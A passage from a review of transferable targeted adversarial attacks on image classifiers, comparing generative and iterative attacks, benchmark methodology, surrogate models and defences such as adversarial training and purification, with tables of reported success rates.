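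TTAA, introduced by Wang, Yang and colleagues in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, also trains one generator per class. It keeps TTP's matching of class probabilities and adds a small network that learns to distinguish the inner features of altered pictures from those of real target pictures. The generator learns to fool this network, while training deletes random squares of the perturbation.

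C-GSP takes the target class as a second input. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, found that a single network performs poorly across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they divided the classes among 10 to 20 generators, assigning similar classes to different ones. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the class label with a text description such as "a photo of a goose". CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts the description into numbers for the generator. The 2024 method, CGNC, also has an optional second round of training to specialise the generator for one class.

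Two more recent multi-target designs borrow techniques from image generation. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents TGAF, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a rough two-dimensional representation of the target class. A second network then uses this representation to produce the perturbation. *Dual-Flow* (2025) builds the altered image over several steps with a flow model, a relative of the diffusion models behind many image generators.

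Several of these ideas have close counterparts among iterative attacks. TTAA, TGAF and CGNC's second round of training all mask parts of the perturbation, so the remaining parts must work without them. The everywhere attack has a similar effect because it feeds the surrogate one block at a time. M3D varies the surrogate's weights during training, while feature mixup varies its features during the attack. Comparing one of these generators with a plain iterative attack therefore mixes the benefit of the generator with that of an idea both kinds of attack can use. With ResNet152 as the surrogate, removing the masking from TGAF lowered its success rate by 4.3 points on convolutional networks (the older design that includes ResNet and Inception) and by 9.1 points on transformers.

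### Which iterative attacks the new generators faced

Four of the papers name the iterative attacks they used as baselines. All four tested at ε = 16:

| Generator | Surrogates | Target classes | Iterative baselines | Loss and steps of the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | VGG19, DenseNet121, ResNet50 | 10 | Momentum, random resizing, Activation Attack, FDA | Figures copied from the TTP paper: cross-entropy at default settings for the first two, 10 steps for FDA |
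| C-GSP | Inception-v3, ResNet152 | 8, and all 1,000 | Momentum, random resizing, smoothing, scaled copies, logit attack | Logit loss for the logit attack; hyperparameters described as optimal |
| TTAA | VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 3 | Basic, momentum, random resizing, 3D rendering, DRA | Not stated |
| TGAF | Inception-v3, ResNet152 | 8 | Logit attack, self-universality, feature mixup with everywhere | Logit loss for the first two; steps not stated |

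Zhao, Chu and colleagues compared M3D with the weakest baselines. They described the logit attack and its large number of steps in their survey of earlier work, but did not run it. M3D's lead, at 94.39% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, is therefore over the same weak baselines that TTP had faced.

TTAA's headline result is 95.13% from VGG19 to DenseNet121. In the same test, random resizing reached 0.94%, but two stronger iterative attacks came much closer. One, which renders the picture onto random 3D objects, reached 72.75%. The other, DRA, which favours directions that move a picture away from the usual distribution of its class, reached 87.70%. DRA beat TTAA on four of the 18 pairs of different models, including VGG19 to SqueezeNet, where DRA scored 74.96% and TTAA scored 31.68%.

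Weak settings may explain some of TTAA's remaining lead. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, TTAA reached 90.49% and the 3D-rendering attack 78.52%. Byun and colleagues ran the rendering attack with the logit loss for 300 steps and got 87.0% on the same pair, while feature mixup reached 90.3%. The tests used different images and targets, and TTAA's three targets include grey owl, the hardest of TTP's ten on VGG16. Still, these figures give little evidence that TTAA beats a converged attack on DenseNet121. On VGG16, TTAA's lead over feature mixup is somewhat larger, at 88.96% to 84.7%.

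The two main claims for CGNC are that it gains 21.46 points over earlier multi-target generators when attacks transfer from ResNet152 to DenseNet121, and that it beats single-target generators after a second round of training. Both compare CGNC only with other generators, so they don't show whether a generator beats a good iterative attack.

*Dual-Flow* reports a lead over iterative attacks on eight target classes and attributes their poor transfer to overfitting the surrogate's decision boundaries. But the logit attack's transfer keeps improving long after the attack has fully succeeded on the surrogate, when overfitting should eventually have made it worse. Iterative attacks do overfit when they lack random transformations, so the explanation fits baselines without them better than it fits iterative attacks in general.

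### M3D against longer attacks

M3D's design follows from a theoretical bound. For a given set of altered pictures, it can be written as

error on the victim ≤ error on the surrogate + largest disagreement between any two good classifiers + a small term

"Error" here means failure to return the target. Earlier generators lower only the first term on the right, while M3D also uses its two copies to estimate and lower the second. However, the bound uses the disagreement among all good classifiers, and two copies of one architecture can cover only some of these. The bound makes M3D's approach plausible but does not guarantee that it transfers to a very different victim.

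A generator trained against one fixed ResNet50 reached 81.73% on DenseNet121. Using two trainable copies raised that to 85.07%, and making the copies disagree raised it to 94.39%. On VGG19, the corresponding figures were 71.26%, 76.86% and 92.41%.

Some of M3D's lead over TTP comes from TTP's choice of loss. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, M3D averaged 93.6% over four victims, 14 points more than TTP but only 3.4 points more than the TTP generator that Weng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy at T = 5. M3D uses ordinary cross-entropy, so setting T = 5 might help it as well.

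Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, gave M3D much stronger opposition. They ran the released TTP and M3D generators against iterative attacks with a calibrated loss and 900 steps, using ResNet50, ε = 16 and the ten-target protocol. Their own attack, S4ST, randomly enlarges or shrinks the picture, applies another random change such as a flip or a rotation, and then rescales separate blocks. The other iterative attacks render the picture on 3D objects (ODI), transform each block differently (SIA), or shuffle and rotate the blocks (BSR). All figures are targeted success rates in percent:

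| Attack | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average of five convolutional networks | Average of five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 38.4 | 35.6 | 53.6 | 26.2 |
| M3D | 65.9 | 67.7 | 80.7 | 58.7 |
| ODI | 62.6 | 53.3 | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| SIA | 53.9 | 64.2 | 74.7 | 48.1 |
| BSR | 62.3 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 47.8 |
| S4ST | 81.3 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 74.6 |

All four iterative attacks beat TTP by a wide margin, even on Inception-v3 and Swin, where TTP had beaten the logit attack. M3D does better than TTP, beating the three older transformations by at least 4.8 points on convolutional networks and 10.6 on transformers, even though they ran for three times the logit attack's usual number of steps. S4ST beats M3D by 9 points on convolutional networks and 16 on transformers.

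Peng and colleagues chose S4ST's settings with an automatic search on ResNet50 over 100 images, while the generators ran as released, so tuning gave S4ST some advantage. This advantage is unlikely to explain a 16-point lead. They reused the same settings on DenseNet121, VGG16 and a transformer surrogate, and S4ST still beat every other transformation. They also found that strong transformations improve a lot when run beyond 300 steps, so a 300-step limit can stop these attacks too early, as a 20-step limit once did with the logit attack.

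S4ST's lead also held on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose training data the attacker doesn't know. Peng and colleagues tried five target classes with 100 images and counted an attack as successful if the target or a close synonym appeared anywhere in the labels the service returned. S4ST succeeded 57% of the time and M3D 35%. The original M3D paper reported a close average for M3D, 38%, and an average of 12% for TTP.

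No published test seems to compare M3D with the combination of feature mixup and everywhere, but each was compared with TTP, which allows a rough indirect comparison. M3D beat TTP by 27.5 points on Inception-v3 and 32.1 on Swin, while feature mixup with everywhere beat TTP by 19.2 and 14.7. M3D would therefore probably have done better on those two victim models. On DenseNet121 the two attacks look about equal, at 94.39% for M3D and 93.7% for feature mixup with everywhere.

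### Multi-target generators and the choice of surrogate

The original C-GSP paper compared C-GSP with the logit attack and reported a very large lead. C-GSP's average success rate over six ordinary victims was 51.1% with one generator for a few target classes, and 29.1% when 10 to 20 generators covered all 1,000 classes. In the everywhere rematch, however, C-GSP lost to the logit attack with everywhere on three of the four victims. The plain logit attack in the 2021 rematch had also scored higher than C-GSP on the same ten targets, by about 8 points on DenseNet121 and 15 on VGG16.

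The surrogates probably explain much of the difference. Inception-v3 is among the worst surrogates for the logit attack. A generator has less trouble with it, as the results that Liu and colleagues published with TGAF suggest. These are average targeted success rates in percent over the nine victims other than the surrogate:

| Attack | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 2.8 | 9.7 |
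| Feature mixup + everywhere | 33.9 | 48.5 |
| C-GSP | 43.3 | 40.3 |
| CGNC | 46.9 | 53.9 |
| TGAF | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Most of the figures in the C-GSP and logit attack rows probably come from the C-GSP paper, although Liu and colleagues write that they reproduced all the baselines with official code and weights. Every figure for these two attacks on the convolutional victims ends in a zero at the second decimal place, unlike the figures in the other rows. With Inception-v3 as the source model, C-GSP's six figures on those victims average 51.1%, exactly the average that Yang and colleagues reported in the C-GSP paper. That paper names DenseNet201 as a victim where the TGAF table has DenseNet121, so one column may compare attacks on two different networks.

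The row for feature mixup with everywhere looks sound despite the missing step count, since its 42.34% from Inception-v3 to DenseNet121 is close to the 40.3% that Zeng and colleagues measured with random targets. TGAF reached 78.30% on the same pair, and it beat feature mixup with everywhere on all nine victims from both surrogates. From ResNet152, its lead is only 1 to 2 points on Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, but about 28 points on the transformer ViT-B and on GoogLeNet.

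TGAF has the best-supported lead of the newer multi-target generators, because its lead held against one of the strongest iterative attacks. CGNC's lead is less consistent. With ResNet152 as the source model, CGNC beat feature mixup combined with the everywhere attack on six victim models but lost by 4 to 9 points on the three from the Inception family.

Liu and colleagues did not include S4ST, which had beaten M3D by a wide margin with ResNet50 as the surrogate. Peng and colleagues did not try Inception-v3 as a surrogate, but with VGG16, another poor surrogate for the logit attack, S4ST averaged 63.0% success over 14 victims with random targets. The transformations used in iterative attacks may therefore explain much of their low success from weak surrogates. Running S4ST from Inception-v3 on TGAF's eight targets would test whether the generator's lead with that surrogate is real, and would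 need no new training.

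## How surrogates, victims, target classes and averaging change the ranking

The comparisons described so far are hard to combine because each group chose its own surrogates, victims and target classes. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested generative and iterative attacks on one set of models. They used the 1,000 competition images at ε = 16, with ResNet50 as the surrogate and 300 steps for iterative attacks. The victims were seven ordinary classifiers and five defended ones. The ordinary classifiers were three convolutional networks (VGG16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

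The published average covers 13 models, because it also includes the surrogate. The other averages in this table are recalculations from the benchmark's individual results. All figures are targeted success rates in percent:

| Attack | Published average | Without ResNet50 | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 56.6 | 53.0 | 82.8 | 73.7 |
| M3D (generator) | 46.8 | 43.3 | 76.0 | 51.3 |
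| Everywhere | 41.3 | 36.4 | 60.5 | 49.1 |
| Feature mixup | 37.7 | 32.4 | 54.7 | 42.4 |
| TTP (generator) | 29.9 | 26.5 | 52.3 | 24.7 |
| Logit attack | 14.8 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 |

L2T is an iterative attack that chooses which transformations to apply to the picture as it runs. It was designed for untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues simply gave it a target. L2T beat the everywhere attack on all seven ordinary victims, and three other untargeted methods had higher averages than three of the four targeted ones. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' statements that the everywhere attack is the state of the art among input transformations and that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat untargeted ones.

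The claim that losses on inner features consistently beat losses on the logits also rests on a single attack, feature mixup. FFT, which fine-tunes an altered image using the surrogate's inner features, averaged 13.3%, slightly less than the logit attack.

### Averages that include the surrogate

The published average includes 13 results, one of which is success on the surrogate, which does not measure transfer. The logit attack averages 14.8% across all 13, but only 11.2% without the 57.2% it scored on the surrogate, ResNet50.

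Leaving out ResNet50 doesn't change the order of the six attacks, but it helps the generators a little because they scored lower on ResNet50 than the best iterative attacks did. M3D's lead over the everywhere attack grows from 5.5 to 6.9 points, and feature mixup's lead over TTP shrinks from about eight points to six.

Excluding one model from the average can reverse the ranking of weaker attacks. Self-universality has a published average of 10.8%, against 8.7% for IDAA, an attack that mixes several transformed copies of the altered image. But self-universality scored 100% on ResNet50, where IDAA scored only 34.3%. Without ResNet50, IDAA averages 6.6% and self-universality 3.4%.

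The distortion is far worse for attacks that use several surrogates. The simplest such attack in the benchmark, which averages over its surrogates, has a published average of 26.2%. Nearly all of this comes from ResNet50, VGG16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. These are apparently its four surrogates, as they are in the untargeted version of the test. On the other nine models it averaged 0.3%.

Including defended victims in the average can also distort the ranking. OPS, another untargeted method, has the same published average as feature mixup, 37.7%, but on the seven ordinary victims it averaged 23.7%, compared with 47.6% for feature mixup. OPS makes up the difference on the defended models, where some of its scores are so far above those of other methods that they may count any wrong label as a success.

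### Rankings that depend on the victim

Two of the benchmark's victims are enough to reverse the ranking of the two families:

| Attack | VGG16 (%) | PiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| M3D (generator) | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| TTP (generator) | 71.8 | 12.6 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 46.0 |
| Feature mixup | 54.2 | 38.1 |

Both generators, TTP and M3D, beat both iterative attacks, feature mixup and the everywhere attack, on VGG16 and lose to both on PiT. Among ordinary victims, TTP beats feature mixup only on VGG16, while M3D beats the everywhere attack on all except PiT. M3D's lead over the everywhere attack is about 15 points on the convolutional victims but only 2 on the transformers.

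VGG16 may suit generators because it is unusually easy to fool with a fixed pattern, as Zhao and colleagues' grey-picture experiment showed. A VGG network was among the victims in the original tests of TTP and M3D, and was one of only two victims in the 2021 comparison. Those tests may have made the generators look slightly better than they are.

Untargeted attacks show the same dependence in a larger comparison. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks against 18 models of four types and found that the ranking could even reverse. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, gradient smoothing ranked last of nine attacks on VGG16, fooling it 31.2% of the time. It ranked first, at 23.7%, on a dynamic network, which processes a shrunken image first and uses finer detail only if its confidence is low.

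Yu and colleagues therefore propose three alternatives to a plain average:

- Combine all the victims into one model by averaging their logits, and attack that.
- Count how many victims each altered picture fools.
- Count a picture as a success only if it fools every victim.

The last of these, which counts only pictures that succeed on all seven ordinary victims, is much stricter. The benchmark's published rates don't show which pictures succeeded, so they give only a ceiling for this share, which is the success rate on the hardest victim. That victim is ViT for all six attacks. The ceiling is 41.5% for L2T, 32.5% for M3D, 23.0% for the everywhere attack, 21.6% for feature mixup, 8.0% for TTP and 2.4% for the logit attack. TTP's ceiling is far below feature mixup's, although the two have fairly similar success rates on the convolutional victims.

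Success rates also depend on which pictures are counted. Yu and colleagues count only those that already fool the surrogate. Counting this way could raise the logit attack's rate on VGG16 from 22.8% to as much as 39.9%, because the attack fooled the surrogate on only 57.2% of pictures. Feature mixup fooled the surrogate on 99.1%, so its rate could barely rise.

A commercial victim is a harder test. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, using all four of their diverse models as surrogates and the same rule for success that Peng and colleagues later used. The logit loss succeeded 18% of the time and cross-entropy 7%. On an untargeted measure, which counts any image that lost its true label, both losses scored 51%.

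### Two networks called ResNet50

Two of the scores on ResNet50 are surprisingly low: the logit attack's 57.2%, and TTP's 71.1%, against 97.02% in its own paper.

Part of the explanation is probably that ResNet50 has two standard sets of weights. According to the PyTorch documentation, users of version 0.12 of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, could load a trained model but not choose its weights. In version 0.13, they can request a set by name, and "DEFAULT" selects the recommended one, which for ResNet50 is the newer set. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use DEFAULT, so they presumably used it themselves.

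The TTP generators are older than that. Naseer and colleagues released their training code in July 2021, and it loads its models from torchvision, so they almost certainly trained the generators against the old weights. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used these generators or trained new ones.

The benchmark's results suggest that it used the ready-made generators. TTP did no better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 (71.1% and 71.8%), and neither did M3D (88.5% and 89.2%). A generator normally does much better on the model it was trained against. In the original experiments, TTP's rate was 19 points higher on ResNet50 than on VGG19. The benchmark's ResNet50 was therefore probably an unseen model for both generators.

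The results on VGG16 fit this explanation. TTP's 71.8% is close to the 75.4% and 78.6% in the earlier comparisons, as expected if the generators were the same. The logit attack, which had to use the benchmark's own ResNet50, fell from 62.7% in its original test to 22.8%. If this inference is right, the two families had different surrogates, and the iterative attacks had the less useful one, at least against VGG16. On Inception-v3, the logit attack rose from 9.4% to 19.4%, so the new surrogate isn't worse for every victim.

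The newer weights can't fully explain the logit attack's low score, though, because ten other iterative attacks reached at least 97% on the same network. The calibrated version did as badly as the plain one, at 56.5%, so the problem may lie in settings that the two attacks share.

An earlier set of results supports the idea that the weights matter. *TransferAttack*, the software behind the benchmark, came in 2024 with results for ResNet18, which has only one set of ImageNet weights in torchvision. There, all three attacks did well on the surrogate: 99.0% for the logit attack, 98.3% for feature mixup and 96.2% for TTP. The averages below cover the seven ordinary victims in each edition, in percent:

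| Attack | From ResNet18 (2024) | From ResNet50 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ODI | 32.0 | 21.9 |
| Feature mixup | 31.0 | 47.6 |
| TTP | 20.2 | 36.6 |
| FFT | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| Logit attack | 12.5 | 14.6 |

With ResNet18 as the surrogate, feature mixup beat TTP on every ordinary victim, including the convolutional ones. TTP's average was 65% of feature mixup's, compared with 77% in the 2026 edition. The increase is consistent with the newer edition favouring generators, but the images and most of the victims also changed.

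The order of the iterative attacks also changed between the editions. ODI, which renders the picture on 3D objects, matched feature mixup when the surrogate was ResNet18 but reached less than half of feature mixup's average when it was ResNet50. FFT went from slightly ahead of the logit attack to clearly behind it. The ranking can therefore depend on the surrogate even among iterative attacks.

### Whether the generators had the same targets

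If the assigned targets of the competition images were drawn uniformly at random from all 1,000 classes, they cover about 630 of them, and TTP would need a generator for each. Wang and colleagues don't say which classes their generators covered. They are unlikely to have trained hundreds of generators each for TTP and M3D, so they probably tested both on a small set of classes, perhaps the usual ten.

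This would slightly inflate the generators' results, since both TTP and the logit attack did three or four points better on DenseNet121 with the usual ten targets than with a wider selection. A difference of that size could explain much of M3D's lead over the everywhere attack on the transformers, but not its 15-point lead on the convolutional victims.

Wang and colleagues warn that methods from different categories are not mutually exclusive. This applies well to the everywhere attack and feature mixup, which work better together than apart, but less well to a generator and an iterative attack, which are usually alternatives. A better reason for caution in comparing those two families is that they probably didn't share a surrogate or a set of targets. The benchmark is fairly good evidence that M3D beats TTP, since both probably had the same old weights and the same kind of targets, but weak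 evidence that M3D beats the everywhere attack. L2T's lead over M3D is more convincing, because L2T won by 16 points on the ordinary victims despite its apparent handicap.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

An attacker can also change the surrogate on purpose. Light adversarial training of a ResNet50 surrogate raised the logit attack's targeted success rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%. In separate experiments, Weng and colleagues reached 55.3% on Inception-v3 with the same kind of surrogate, so the details of the training or the attack evidently matter a lot.

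A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint details that small perturbations can change. The perturbation then has to look more like a goose to raise the network's goose logit. Zhao and colleagues argue that targeted transfer depends on such robust, meaningful features because different models are likely to learn them, whereas untargeted attacks can succeed without them.

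This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where Wang and colleagues describe the newer ResNet50 weights as more robust, yet the logit attack transfers worse from them to VGG16. But the two kinds of robustness differ, because the newer weights come from stronger data augmentation (training on cropped, recoloured and otherwise changed pictures), not from training on attacked pictures.

Changing the surrogate can help more than changing the attack. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, averaged 86.4% success, compared with 38.3% for the ordinary momentum attack. None of the repeat comparisons trained a generator and ran an iterative attack on the same slightly robust surrogate. When an iterative attack that uses such a surrogate is compared with an old TTP generator, it has an advantage that the generator could probably share if it were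 retrained on one too.

### How likely the target already was

A classifier ranks all 1,000 classes for every picture. For a photograph of a swan, goose may come second and fire truck near the bottom. Zhao and colleagues ran 300-step attacks at several positions on this list. The figures are targeted success rates in percent:

| Target's original rank | Logit | Po+Trip | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
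| 2nd | 83.8 | 82.6 | 89.9 |
| 10th | 81.3 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| 200th | 75.0 | 58.4 | 49.7 |
| 500th | 71.0 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| 800th | 65.1 | 49.1 | 37.0 |
| 1,000th | 52.8 | 38.2 | 25.1 |

The logit attack's success rate falls from 83.8% when the target is the second-ranked class to 52.8% when it is the last-ranked class. Cross-entropy's success rate falls much further, from 89.9% to 25.1%. Cross-entropy is the best of the three losses for the second-ranked class but the worst for every other rank tested, so a researcher who tested only the easiest targets would choose the wrong loss for the others.

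Cross-entropy's early lead makes sense because, when the target is already the second most likely class, the main obstacle is the original class. Cross-entropy lowers that class's score as well as raising the target's, while the logit loss only raises the target's. For an unlikely target, the attack has to add much more evidence for the target class, and cross-entropy's fading gradient becomes a bigger problem.

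Random targets mostly avoid the easiest classes, since only about one in a hundred falls among the ten most likely. The difficulty of a fixed target is less predictable because it depends on the source images. Grey owl, for example, is a likely second choice for many bird pictures but an unlikely one for a picture of a lorry. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the test with TTP. Generators might do better on unlikely targets if they add much the same pattern to every picture, but this guess is untested.

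### The rules that benchmarks have proposed

Li and colleagues built the benchmark TA-Bench to address the problem of narrow tests. Each of its ten models takes a turn as the surrogate while the others serve as victims. They report the average over all surrogates along with the best and worst cases, so an attack can't look good merely because its inventors picked a favourable surrogate. They set ε = 8, run 100 steps and use 5,000 images that every victim originally classifies correctly.

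Another of their rules is that new methods should start from a strong basic attack. Otherwise, a new loss may seem to help only because the baseline lacks a transformation that would have helped as much. Their best combination, which included resizing, shifting, added noise and momentum, cut the victims' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding more could weaken the attack. Accuracy rose to 43.12% with scaled copies of the picture and to 44.11% with other images mixed in.

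Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in their 2022 work on good practices that attacks with the same budget ε can differ greatly in how noticeable their changes are. This matters here because generators are thought to rely on visible patterns of the target class.

Suya and colleagues conclude that a baseline should have all the resources of the method it is compared with. In one of their examples, a newer attack needed an average of 1,242 queries to the victim, while an older one needed 2,317. But the newer attack also had four surrogate models to learn from. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same surrogates, it needed only 117 queries. They also recommend comparing methods designed for plentiful data with methods designed for scarce data, including tests at several amounts of data in between. The controlled comparisons don't include a test of this kind, in which an iterative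 attack could use TTP's source and target pictures.

Here is how the main comparisons of generators with strong iterative attacks measure up on the basic points:

| Comparison | Iterative steps | Surrogates | Ordinary victims | ε | Same targets for both families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 rematch (Zhao and colleagues) | 300 | ResNet50; four ResNets together | 2 | 16 and 8 | Yes |
| Everywhere rematch (Zeng and colleagues) | 200 | ResNet50 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
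| Fine-tuning rematch (Zeng and colleagues) | 170 | ResNet50 | 3 | 16 and 8 | Yes |
| S4ST against M3D (Peng and colleagues) | 900 | ResNet50 | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| TGAF's tests (Liu and colleagues) | Not stated | Inception-v3; ResNet152 | 9 | 16 | Yes |
| 2026 benchmark (Wang and colleagues) | 300 | ResNet50 | 7 | 16 | Not stated |

The comparisons handle convergence and target classes best. All the stated step counts are far above the old limit of 20, and five of the six comparisons clearly used the same target classes for generative and iterative attacks. Victim models have become more varied since 2021, when only two convolutional networks represented all unseen models.

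The evidence is weakest on surrogates. Five of the six comparisons rely on ResNet50 or closely related models, and only TGAF's tests include a poor surrogate such as Inception-v3. TA-Bench includes TTP and C-GSP, but it can't fill this gap because it measures how often victims still give the correct label, rather than how often they give the target label.

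## Adversarially trained models, input transformations and purification

Most of the victim models compared so far were undefended classifiers. A defended model is either trained to resist adversarial perturbations or placed behind a processing step that tries to remove them. Most of these defences reduce the success rate of targeted transfer attacks to almost zero, so many published differences between attacks on defended models amount to a few images in a thousand.

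### How each defence works

Adversarial training attacks the classifier during its own training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write its goal as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, L is the classification loss, and E is the average over training pictures x with true labels y. For each batch of pictures, training searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The ε in this formula is the training radius, which can be much smaller than the attacker's budget. The search normally takes several gradient steps per batch, which makes training slow. Awad and colleagues use a faster version that repeats each batch several times and gets the gradients for the weights and pixels from the same computation.

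JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily, so faint pixel-by-pixel noise often disappears while broad changes in colour or shape remain.

Median blur replaces each value with the median of the values around it, usually in a 5 × 5 window. Suppose all 25 values in a window are 120. If an attacker raises 12 of them to 136, the median stays at 120, but raising a thirteenth moves it to 136. Median blur therefore removes scattered noise but not wide patterns.

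Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, so a targeted perturbation succeeds only if the target label is the most common.

HGD trains a denoising network D to clean an attacked picture x′ so that the classifier's high-level features F match those of the original picture x, by minimizing ‖F(D(x′)) − F(x)‖. Matching only the pixels would be a weaker goal, because small leftover errors can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. NRP also matches deep features, but its training needs no labels.

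DiffPure first mixes the picture with random noise η:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · η

Diffusion-based purification first adds noise to the attacked image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then turns the noisy image into a clean one. The noise masks the faint perturbation, and the model fills in details typical of real images. The noise setting a, between 0 and 1, must be chosen carefully because too much noise also masks the object.

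Defences usually cost some accuracy on unaltered pictures. Naseer and colleagues measured the cost for ResNet50 on the ImageNet validation set:

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.15 | – |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 73.73 | −2.42 |
| Adversarial training, radius 1 | 72.05 | −4.10 |
| NRP | 73.21 | −2.94 |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 70.82 | −5.33 |
| Median blur, 5 × 5 | 61.30 | −14.85 |

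### TTP's original defence tests

Naseer and colleagues trained their generators on an ordinary ResNet50, or on four ordinary ResNets together, and tested them on ResNet50s that had been through other kinds of training. One victim had learned from pictures repainted in artistic styles, which makes surface texture an unreliable clue. Two others had been through adversarial training. Each cell gives the targeted success rate in percent at ε = 16 and then at ε = 32, with the larger version of the ten-target protocol:

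| Generator | Stylised training | Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | Adversarial training, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 12.96 / 28.07 | 1.88 / 26.32 | 0.34 / 6.36 |
| CDA | 9.21 / 19.65 | 2.10 / 27.60 | 0.39 / 6.74 |
| TTP | 30.17 / 41.52 | 4.63 / 46.82 | 0.56 / 16.35 |
| TTP, four ResNets | 57.75 / 70.70 | 14.23 / 70.22 | 1.24 / 34.21 |

Naseer and colleagues give the training radii without units, but the radii are almost certainly on the 0-to-255 scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 1 would allow training to replace any image with any other, and no classifier could learn from that, let alone reach 72% accuracy.

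At ε = 16, TTP could therefore change each value by 32 times the radius used to train the weaker model and 16 times the radius used to train the stronger one. Yet it reached the target only 4.63% and 0.56% of the time, respectively, compared with 97.02% on the ordinary ResNet50, which has the same architecture. Even very light adversarial training almost stops targeted transfer from an ordinary surrogate at the usual budget.

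On the stronger model, TTP succeeds in 0.56% of attempts and CDA in 0.39%. Each rate comes from about 500,000 attempts, so sampling error can't explain the difference, but it amounts to only about 850 extra successes and has little practical meaning. TTP's lead is large enough to matter at ε = 32, where it is 19 percentage points on the weaker model and 10 on the stronger.

A supplementary test adds iterative attacks to that generator-only comparison, using the smaller version of the ten-target protocol. Against the radius-0.5 model, the multi-layer version of FDA reached 0.6% at ε = 16 and 4.7% at ε = 32, while random resizing with cross-entropy reached 0.2% and 0.5%. TTP's 46.82% at ε = 32 is roughly ten times FDA's rate, but FDA and random resizing are the same weak baselines used in the rest of the TTP experiments. A converged logit attack might have done much better at ε = 32, where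 there is clearly more room for improvement than at ε = 16.

Naseer and colleagues also put four processing steps in front of ordinary VGG19 and DenseNet121 victims: JPEG, a version of JPEG adapted to neural networks, median blur and NRP. Ordinary JPEG protected the victims least. NRP protected them best up to ε = 16 but failed quickly above that, and median blur protected them best at ε = 32. However, median blur also lowered VGG19's accuracy on unaltered images by about 20 points. TTP beat GAP and CDA against all four defences. The test included no iterative attacks, so it doesn't show whether a generator's patterns survive JPEG or blur better than those of a logit attack.

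### Both families against the same defences

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues ran generators and 300-step iterative attacks against the same five defences at ε = 16. All figures are targeted success rates in percent:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.6 |
| Feature mixup | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
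| Everywhere | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 56.3 |
| L2T | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 86.8 |
| TTP (generator) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 57.8 |
| M3D (generator) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 80.2 |

If each rate covers all 1,000 test images, 0.1% is one image. On the adversarially trained model, five of the six attacks succeeded on two images and the logit attack on one, so the results are too close to rank the attacks. Against randomised smoothing, the generators succeeded on three or four images and the iterative attacks on none. That difference is suggestive at most, especially since the generators probably had different surrogate weights and perhaps easier targets.

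NRP and DiffPure separate the weakest attacks from the rest. TTP succeeded on 18 pictures against NRP and 15 against DiffPure, while the logit attack succeeded on none and one. Gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, but TTP still failed more than 98% of the time. Of the two strongest attacks, M3D succeeded on eight more pictures than L2T against NRP and twelve fewer against DiffPure, and neither difference is clear. M3D's result against NRP is slightly surprising, because L2T was well ahead of it on ordinary victim models. A generator's patterns may survive NRP a little better, but a lead of eight pictures is weak evidence for this.

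TTP's 0.2% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model is lower than the 0.56% that Naseer and colleagues measured on a model trained at radius 1. The benchmark's model was probably trained at a larger radius. Accuracy tends to fall as the training radius grows, and this model mislabelled about 40% of pictures under even the weakest untargeted attacks, while the radius-1 model mislabelled 28% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

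### Why HGD is different

HGD is an exception to Wang and colleagues' statement that all targeted attacks have limited effectiveness against defences, since L2T got past it 86.8% of the time and M3D 80.2%. That 6.6-point difference is too large to be sampling error. The TTP, everywhere and feature mixup attacks are within four points of one another, too close to rank, and all three are more than 20 points ahead of the logit attack.

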